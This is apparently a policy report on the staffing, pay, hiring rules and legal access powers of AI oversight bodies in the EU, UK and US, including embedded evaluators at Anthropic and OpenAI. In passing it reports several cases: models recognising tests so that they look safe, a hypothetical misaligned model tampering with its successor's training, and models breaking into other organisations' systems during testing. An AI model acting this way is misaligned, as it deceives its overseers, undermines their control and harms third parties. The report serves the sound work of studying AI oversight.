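Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office, the same number as in the Commission's estimate, and described their job as monitoring AI companies in general. The Commission's estimate, however, covered AI systems and the sandbox. Supervising the underlying general-purpose models was an earlier duty of the Office and had its own staff. Counting the 38 as extra staff for model testing may therefore overstate how many people the Office has for it.

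Pour Demain, a European think tank, found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Christoph does not report the calculation behind the recommendation, so it is unclear how much work Pour Demain expected each person to do or how many models it expected there to be in 2030.

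Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If that unit does most of the work on frontier models, Pour Demain's recommendation would almost quadruple the team.

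In 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* also used the number 160, but for the entire Office, and warned that this might be too few because the Office has many tasks unrelated to frontier models. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) that the Office needed over 200 people to implement the rules in 2025, when it had about 85 staff, only around 30 of whom were doing that work. These figures and Pour Demain's are hard to compare because they cover different groups of employees.

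Budgets are even harder to compare across the Atlantic. The Commission expected its 53 posts to cost about €7.7 million in 2027, or roughly €146,000 each including associated spending. Pour Demain's 160 people would cost about €23 million a year at that rate, but about $73 million with the Institute for Progress's assumptions about salaries, overheads, contracts and computing. The Commission's figure includes only €0.5 million beyond staff and administration, so it could pay for little computing or outside testing. Headcounts are therefore a safer basis for comparison, if the people counted do the same kind of work.

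### What the number should scale with

The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its centre if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. This comparison gives some indication of political priorities but is a poor guide to need, because the same test takes the same work in either country.

The workload depends more directly on the number of risk areas, companies and models, and on the speed of releases. Each of these factors calls for different staff.

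The number of risk areas largely determines how many specialists a body needs to build tests. If a government decides to test for biological weapons risks, it needs biologists and a new set of tasks, whether it plans to examine one model or thirty. A body may need fewer specialists of its own if it shares this work with other departments. The Institute, for example, expects departments with relevant expertise, such as Energy and Homeland Security, to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

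The work of gathering information and enforcing the rules grows with the number of companies, because someone has to know each company's safety plan, read its incident reports and keep in touch with its staff. The workload also depends on how companies behave. One company that disputes every request could occupy more of the regulator's lawyers than five that cooperate. Christoph notes that the Commission expects to send more requests for information, and more detailed ones, to companies that have not signed its code of practice for general-purpose models.

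Computing costs and the work of running tests and reading transcripts increase with the number of models. AI tools can do some of the reading, so the work might eventually depend less on the number of models. A new version may also need only some of the tests run on the previous one, so the number of releases can overstate the work.

The speed of releases affects staffing because testing has deadlines. Suppose that an institute examines twelve models a year in five risk areas, and each examination takes four specialists three weeks. That is 720 person-weeks of work, which about sixteen people working 44 weeks a year could in theory do. But a virologist cannot fill in for a hacker, so examining one model in all five areas at the same time takes twenty people. If three companies announce releases in the same month, examining all three models at once takes sixty.

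An institute that hired only enough testers for the average workload would miss deadlines, but if it hired the sixty needed at the peak, most of them would be idle for much of the year. A sensible compromise is to have the same people build tests in quiet months and run them in busy ones. In the Institute's estimate, about 109 people work on developing and running evaluations, which should be enough to cover that peak if their skills match the tests required. The centre would have to accept that the development of new tests slows when several models arrive together.

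Older regulators can help show what a budget leaves out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, employs thousands of people and stations resident inspectors at every operating plant. The inspectors learn how a plant normally runs and can walk into the control room when something goes wrong. An AI oversight body would need evaluators embedded at each company to have the same continuous presence. Two at each of six companies would mean twelve posts, not counting managers or cover for leave, and the Institute's workstreams include no such team.

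Dividing the nuclear regulator's staff by the number of reactors would give a misleading ratio for AI. The regulator also oversees radioactive materials in hospitals and industry. It can spend years reviewing a reactor design before anyone builds it, and the plant stays in one place for decades, whereas an AI developer can change a model within days and run copies of it in many data centres. The nuclear regulator also decides whether a plant may operate, while the US centre has so far mainly tested and advised. If Congress gave the centre the power to license models, the centre would need many more lawyers, inspectors and case officers than the Institute has budgeted for.

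Christoph considers the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent for the AI Office. Both deal with a few very large companies whose products change constantly. The Commission's enforcement team could draw on years of experience with competition cases and a larger staff than the AI Office has, but none of its early proceedings led to a fine in the first year. A budget for enforcing AI rules should therefore cover several years of work on the same case and enough staff to test new models released during that time.

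## Recruiting specialists and setting up a new institution

Many of the people a government needs most for AI oversight already have well-paid jobs at AI companies. The government also has to hire from several professions at the same time. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for about 40 new staff, lists ten kinds of technology specialist, from experts in computer chips to social scientists. It also asks for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff.

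### Why the professions cannot replace one another

| Skill | Main work | What can go wrong if someone from another field does it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research | Designs tests and works out what the scores mean | An engineer runs the test correctly but does not notice that the model recognised it as a test |
| Software engineering | Builds test environments that can handle thousands of runs | A researcher's prototype breaks halfway through |
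| Cyber security | Writes realistic attacks and judges whether they would work | A researcher mistakes success on a textbook exercise for a real threat |
| Biology and chemistry | Identifies the hard steps in making a weapon and checks the model's advice | A programmer cannot tell correct instructions from plausible nonsense |
| Law | Drafts requests and orders that will survive an appeal | A scientist obtains good evidence in a way that a court rejects |
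| Investigation | Secures records, interviews staff and reconstructs events | A lawyer knows what to prove but asks for the wrong logs |
| Operations | Runs hiring, purchasing, deadlines and confidential files | Scientists do the paperwork and test fewer models |

UK AISI's job adverts reflect these differences, and someone could easily qualify for one post but have no chance of getting another. AISI asks *Research Scientist* applicants for evidence of excellent research, such as published papers. For the *Cyber Security Researcher* post, which offers similar pay, it asks for practical experience, including writing scripts for automation or security tools.

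Some posts require expertise in two professions. In August 2026 AISI advertised for a specialist who had worked directly with biological AI models, could write maintainable code, and understood a field such as molecular biology or protein science. Few people meet all three requirements, and drug companies want to hire them too.

Some skills gaps are easier to close than others. A good software engineer can probably learn to build AI tests within months, especially with the free testing software that UK AISI publishes, but a biologist takes years to learn which laboratory steps beginners fail at.

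### How Britain built its institute

UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government created in 2023. The idea came from a Downing Street meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived as chair in June, Nitarshan Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. Rajkumar had paused his doctorate in April to join.

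According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), Hogarth reported to both the Prime Minister and the science secretary. The taskforce's director was Ollie Ilott, a civil servant who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office and had a reputation for building teams. The pairing was sensible because Hogarth had invested in AI companies and could talk to researchers as an insider, while Ilott knew how to get decisions from the government.

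The taskforce borrowed part of its first team from other organisations. Yarin Gal became research director but kept his post at Oxford. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, agreed to join on secondment, which meant working for the taskforce while remaining on the non-profit's staff. The taskforce also worked with outside specialists, including the security firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, the evaluator that later became METR. These arrangements gave it expertise within weeks, which mattered because Britain was hosting an international AI summit that November.

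At first the taskforce measured its growth by its researchers' combined years of frontier AI experience. In September 2023 it reported more than 50 years. Hogarth raised the figure to 150 in his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*. The measure was flattering because it did not show how many people could run a test.

Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, counted 23 technical researchers at the institute in February 2024 and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* put the number at more than 30 in May. By August 2025 the institute had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. In mid-2026 the institute put its technical staff at more than 100. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, but this probably referred only to the technical staff.

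The AI Security Institute may now be growing more slowly. In October 2026 it listed eight openings, four of which were only calls for expressions of interest.

### Exemptions from the hiring rules

The taskforce called itself a start-up, but many government rules still applied to it, including the Treasury's spending controls and the department's rules on conflicts of interest.

The most important exemption concerned recruitment. British departments normally have to fill posts through "fair and open competition", but the law allows the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this hiring, to make exceptions. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute obtained one. In 2024 the institute told the Commission that it was competing for people who expected to start work about a week after applying.

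The Commission responded by piloting "Class Approvals", each covering a type of post. The institute could hire a small number of people under them if it gave candidates several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the appointments and raised the limit as the institute improved its procedures and reporting. It has since extended the approach to other organisations, and it publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

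Exceptions of this kind last for a fixed period. A 2024 advert from the AI Safety Institute offered terms of 12 to 24 months. If 100 people served two-year terms, the institute would have to replace or renew 50 every year. Many would leave just as they had learned to test models well.

The AI Security Institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, while its other staff have to meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules. Security vetting reduces the benefit, because the lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from California may therefore wait years to see the intelligence that some tests depend on.

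### What the founders found difficult

Hogarth's progress reports also served to attract recruits, so they emphasise the taskforce's successes. But in the second report he acknowledged that the hardest part of building the taskforce was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. He attributed this to the rapid rise in researchers' pay, the prestige of AI companies and the chance to learn there.

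The taskforce started recruiting in 2023, but the Civil Service Commission dates the institute's request for help to 2024. A government starting now could agree on hiring exemptions before it advertises the first post.

The institute has also had to replace its leaders. In mid-2026, Adam Beaumont was its interim director. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had helped to set up the institute. In September, she announced that she would leave that full-time job because of personal circumstances and become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). An institution that attracts recruits through a few admired people needs successors whom researchers will also want to work for.

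### Slower hiring in Brussels

The EU AI Office advertised its first jobs, for technology specialists and administrative assistants, in March 2024. Nine months later, the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) described those posts as still "undergoing recruitment". The Office eventually hired 27 technology specialists from two recruitment rounds in 2024. Its safety unit attracted some strong candidates, including Jan Brauner from Oxford, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI.

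The Commission's procedures help explain the delay. Its 2026 call was for contract agents, who start on a one-year contract and can stay for up to six years. Candidates must be EU citizens, know a second EU language and pass a multiple-choice test run by the EU's personnel selection office. They first enter their details in a database. When a post becomes vacant, officials look for the best matches and may invite them to take the test or attend an interview. Passing the test does not guarantee a job, and the posts depend on the 2027 budget.

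Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, told Transformer in 2025 that hiring at the Office took several months and that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. These candidates were already willing to accept public sector pay, so the Office could have hired more of them just by deciding faster.

The citizenship rule excludes most British and American researchers. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small and that many people in it moved to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris.

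Recruiters also face pressure to balance staff nationalities across the 27 member states. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that a formal rule required this. However, the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), a vacancy notice from July, refers to a list of underrepresented member states, so nationality has at least some formal role in recruitment.

The EU AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which drew on reporting by Politico. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the Office, managed the unit in the meantime. Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving Commission official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, took over in January 2026.

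Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser by about the start of August 2026.

### Counting the AI Office's staff

Published counts of the Office's staff differ, partly because they cover different groups. For example, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts only the unit that evaluates frontier models.

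| Date | Group | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Whole AI Office | More than 125 | Transformer |
| Between April and July 2026 | Whole AI Office | More than 140 | Agence Europe |
| Between April and July 2026 | AI safety unit | More than 40 | Agence Europe |
| 28 July 2026 | AI safety unit | 36 | Stan |
| About 2 August 2026 | AI safety unit | 37 | tportal |
| About 2 August 2026 | Safety unit and regulation unit together | 71 | Politis |

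The lower counts for the safety unit may leave out some temporary or seconded staff, or a few people may have left. Either way, the unit had roughly 40 people when the Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August.

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported the Office's expansion by 38 people on 31 July, but the Office had probably not hired them yet. The Commission was accepting applications until 8 September for about 40 jobs that it expected to fill during 2027. If it fills them all, the two enforcement units will grow by more than half.

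The EU's selection office also began a larger competition in September 2026, for 240 AI specialists and 254 cyber security specialists across the EU's institutions, according to insider.gr's *Κομισιόν*. Candidates have to pass tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, then a multiple-choice test in their own field and a writing test. This process may select good officials, but it is slow when an institution needs someone to test a model due for release within a month.

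Uuk pointed out that many of UK AISI's staff can concentrate on advanced models and do not have to regulate anyone. The AI Office has more than 100 responsibilities, so it needs lawyers and administrators that a research institute does not. Comparing total headcounts is therefore unfair, but the difference in duties does not explain why the Office took so long to appoint the head of its safety unit.

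### American routes into government

The ordinary federal pay scale stops at GS-15, but NIST has its own system, which groups grades into broader bands and links pay to performance. This gives managers more freedom in setting a recruit's pay, although a federal ceiling still applies.

NIST can also use direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip some of the usual hiring steps when it faces a severe shortage of candidates. CAISI's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a job notice from mid-2026, explains that managers do not have to rank applicants or give preference to veterans. Applicants send a résumé of no more than two pages.

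The same notice contains conditions that might put people off. The appointment can last up to four years, but the first year may be a trial. The job then ends automatically unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person is in the public interest. A researcher with a secure job elsewhere might hesitate over that even if the salary were acceptable. Recruits also have to pass a drug test and disclose their finances every year.

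Federal law offers a few ways around the pay ceiling. An agency can seek permission to pay someone in a "critical position" as much as a cabinet secretary. It can also use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to borrow staff from universities and some non-profits, who keep their usual salary. These assignments last two years and may be extended for two more. The Act does not cover employees of private companies.

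In December 2025 CAISI also invited guest researchers, who work at NIST while employed elsewhere, and proposed collaborations with non-profits. These arrangements are quick and cheap, but the guests eventually leave, and some may work for organisations with an interest in the centre's findings. The centre has offices in San Francisco and Washington, so recruits from AI companies may not have to move.

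### Public pay and company pay

| Employer | Pay for technical staff | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, below senior leaders | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000) | May 2026 |
| US centre, top of the ordinary federal scale | $195,200 | 2025 |
| EU AI Office, in job adverts | $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax | 2025 |
| EU-wide competition for AI specialists | From €8,911 a month | September 2026 |
| Leading AI companies | Often more than $1 million, including shares | 2025 |

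UK AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to a civil service salary. In its advert for a cyber security researcher, the highest grade had a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of up to £66,230, which could almost double the pay. The employer's pension contribution depends only on the base salary, so the allowance is worth somewhat less than an equal rise in salary.

The figure for companies comes from Transformer, which reported that a few people receive packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Salaries in company job adverts are usually much lower because they leave out shares, so a comparison based on adverts would understate the gap. Shares can lose value and a government pension is more secure, but a difference of $800,000 a year is far too large for a pension to offset.

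An oversight body needs lawyers and operations staff as well as highly paid researchers. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector. The Office should therefore be able to compete for many of its non-technical staff, and would do best to save any special allowances for technical posts.

### Where fellows and trainees went

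Fellowships are meant to enlarge the pool of specialists. GovAI, a London-based research organisation, runs three-month fellowships in which participants complete a supervised project on AI governance. It hosted 81 of these fellows in 2025 and received about 18,000 applications, more than 220 for each place, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

About 60 per cent of GovAI's alumni were in a longer-term AI governance job a year after their fellowship. Most of the others were studying, in temporary posts or working in other fields. The 2025 fellows had finished less than a year before, so this figure covers only earlier, smaller groups.

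The 60 per cent also includes people who work for think tanks and companies. GovAI's 2025 fellows went to UK AISI, but also to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Many graduates of a programme this selective would probably have succeeded without any training. The results show that fellows stay in the field but are weaker evidence that fellowships solve governments' staffing problems.

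The number of applicants suggests that the shortage is mainly of experienced people. A new institute could find plenty of capable beginners, but it would need senior researchers to supervise them. GovAI has also noticed a shortage of staff for work such as operations and programme management, and introduced a separate fellowship track for these roles in 2026.

Secondments help more directly because the person starts working for the government immediately. GovAI has lent researchers to Britain's science department and the OECD. Britain and Canada planned similar exchanges between their institutes in 2024 (techUK, 2024). A small institute could use such an exchange to learn a testing method it could not afford to develop.

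Training existing officials meets a different need from recruiting specialists. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reported that a course a UK AISI employee helped to develop has reached more than 400 civil servants. The course gives them a basic understanding of frontier AI, which should help them ask better questions and understand the answers, but it will not equip them to test a model.

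### Would higher pay solve the problem?

Higher pay would help, but other things also affect recruitment. The top ordinary salaries at UK AISI (£145,000) and the US centre ($195,200) are almost the same in dollars, yet UK AISI is larger, partly because it has a bigger budget. Its top salary also compares better with London salaries than the US centre's does with those in San Francisco. Faster hiring and the freedom to recruit foreigners probably helped too.

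Many of UK AISI's recruits turned down packages worth millions of dollars, according to the New York Times, and some described their time there as a "tour of duty". Jade Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI in 2023. In TIME's *Jade Leung*, she said that a body representing the public, outside the companies that develop AI, should decide how to govern it.

Hogarth gave up even more, and no public salary could have made up for it. He sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, before the company's value rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to a possible $900 billion in 2026.

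These accounts come from people who accepted the job, so they cannot show how many others refused it because of the money. A 25-year-old or someone who has already made a fortune can afford a tour of duty, but a mid-career engineer with children and a mortgage may not be able to, and that engineer may be best able to supervise the beginners.

Access to unreleased models also attracts specialists. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model, and the institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Few jobs outside AI companies offer work like this. However, the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their models, so people who mainly want to understand how to build one still have a good reason to join a company.

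Less is known about why people leave. At least two members of the AI Office moved to UK AISI in 2025, possibly for better pay, more freedom or more interesting work. Rajkumar, the department's first frontier AI researcher, was working on international policy at Anthropic by November 2025. Neither case shows that pay was the reason. Institutes could cheaply ask everyone who leaves or turns down an offer for their reasons, and publish the combined results.

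For now, the best-supported reform is to hire faster, because the AI Office has lost willing candidates by taking too long to hire them. Pay rises could then go to the posts that remain hard to fill. Giving 100 technical staff an extra £50,000 each would cost UK AISI £5 million a year before pensions and tax, about 8 per cent of its annual funding. Its highest salary would rise to roughly $260,000, about a quarter of a $1 million package. The rise would attract few people who want to maximise their income, but it could let experienced engineers who already want the job afford to take it.

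## Legal powers and access to models

Even the best specialists can judge only what a company agrees, or is legally required, to show them. The EU AI Office now has legal powers over model developers, while the American and British institutes still rely mainly on companies' agreement.

### Five levels of access

| Access | Question it can answer | Staff needed | Security needed |
|---|---|---|---|
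| Public interface | What can an ordinary customer get the model to do? | Testers and subject specialists | Careful handling of dangerous results |
| Version without safeguards | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | The same people, plus engineers who can give the model an attacker's tools | Isolated test systems and strict control over who logs in |
| Internal records | Did the company test properly, and what has already gone wrong? | Investigators, lawyers and researchers who know what to ask for | Confidential storage that protects trade secrets |
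| Training information | Did something in the training encourage the behaviour? | Researchers who have trained large models | Usually the company's own machines, because a leak could help competitors |
| Presence inside the company | Do staff follow the safety plan, and what has nobody reported? | Senior people who can spend months on site | Vetting, and checks on what leaves the building |

Testers sometimes need only the lowest level of access. For example, to find out whether a product's filters block questions about nerve agents, a tester should use the product as a customer would. Open-weight models are the easiest to test without safeguards, because anyone can download and modify them. NIST reports that the US centre evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

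Other developers keep their models on their own servers and have to supply a special version. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as near-final versions. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves during training. A tester can compare several checkpoints to find out roughly when a behaviour began.

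In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Evaluators who read it may find that the model gave a safe answer because it recognised that it was being tested, which they could not tell from the answer alone.

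Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for the deepest access. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model.

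Deeper access also gives outsiders more information that a thief or a competitor would want, so companies prefer evaluators to work on company computers in company offices. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes evaluators depend on the company for their working conditions as well as their evidence.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

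Under Article 91, the Office can require a developer to hand over technical documentation, training data summaries and other records. In each request, the Office must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information it requires and set a deadline. It must also warn the developer that an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer could lead to a fine.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can also do this after its scientific panel, a group of independent experts, issues an alert about a systemic risk. It can appoint panel members to do the testing. It can demand access to the model, including source code, through a software connection or other technical means. Before demanding access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

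Under Article 93, the Office can require a company to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can make the company restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation by promising to change its behaviour.

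Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines itself. This avoids the uneven enforcement that has slowed EU data protection law, where 27 national authorities share the work.

None of the powers Christoph describes would let the Office station its own staff inside a company. The Office also needs testers who can use the access Article 92 provides, and its safety unit had only about 40 people when the powers took effect.

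### The first information requests

The Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reported that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, so the later date may come from the public announcement.

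According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. The second set gives companies a reason to join the talks, which is one way legal powers can support cooperation.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Wilson Sonsini warns that failing to comply with a request may itself lead to a fine.

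In October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their models broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably because its duties apply to models on the EU market and both companies were running tests when the break-ins happened. Virkkunen has argued that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48.

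Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). To justify such an order, the Office would need strong evidence, preferably from its own tests. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was still building secure environments for testing advanced models in September. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had begun a formal evaluation, ordered a company to change a model or imposed a fine under these articles.

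### Voluntary testing in the United States

In August 2024 the US centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that allowed it to test major new models before and after release, and it later ran joint pre-release tests with UK AISI. No law requires companies to give the centre access to their models.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 also relies on consent. Under it, agencies must create a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order expressly rules out using the framework to impose licences or require government permission for new models.

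The American AI Security Act, Gottheimer and Lawler's bill of 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before they first release it and before they deploy a substantially modified version. Developers would have to explain how they trained and tested the model and how they planned to deploy it. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In most cases, the developer could deploy the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations.

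The bill leaves much of the practical arrangement to detailed rules that the Commerce Department would write later with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. In mid-November it was before the House committees on Intelligence and on Energy and Commerce. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

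American authorities can already force companies to disclose information after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit lets the state seek internal records through the court, but it may take years and doesn't give anyone access to the next model before release.

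### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him and said that evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving the outside evaluator METR employee-like access. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic became more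 open as they went on.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can criticise in public. METR has the highest tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

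OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor training. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the company's own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's work, so that arrangement resembles technical consulting more than outside oversight.

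The terms differ considerably between the two companies (CNA; Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026; UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*; Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
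| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Agreed models, periods and questions, including training data and checkpoints | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on any request for more access |
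| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can therefore see evidence that the public cannot, but the committee is part of the organisation being assessed.

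Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that outsiders need free contact with employees because employees "help you find your blind spots".

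OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of credible evaluators but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, which asks for less, and did not mention the September promise.

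### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's first results, published on 5 November, concerned how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Faster progress could leave less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It based this judgement partly on a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive internal data, so an evaluator with access only to the public model could not have checked the claim in the same way.

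METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check much of that evidence. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

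Anthropic had more formal control over an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. It redacted nothing, probably because the reviewers had less access and so fewer secrets to reveal. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness. Deeper access can improve an evaluator's conclusions while making them harder for anyone else to verify.

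### Can oversight rely on goodwill?

The argument for voluntary access is that a willing company gives more useful help. An engineer who wants an investigation to succeed may mention a log file that nobody thought to request, whereas a company that fears a fine will have lawyers check every answer. Both sides can also change the terms quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators it trusts can examine that material and report their conclusions.

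A company can withdraw its help with an evaluation or narrow the terms of access, especially when the findings might damage it. An evaluator may also accept poor terms because the alternative is no access.

Outsiders investigated the attack on Hugging Face through both voluntary access and legal powers, so it allows a fair comparison of the two. Voluntary access was faster and produced more detail. METR published its detailed findings on 26 August, two days after the AI Office probably sent its first requests. The Office could not have moved that fast with powers only weeks old, but it was still seeking information about the incident in October.

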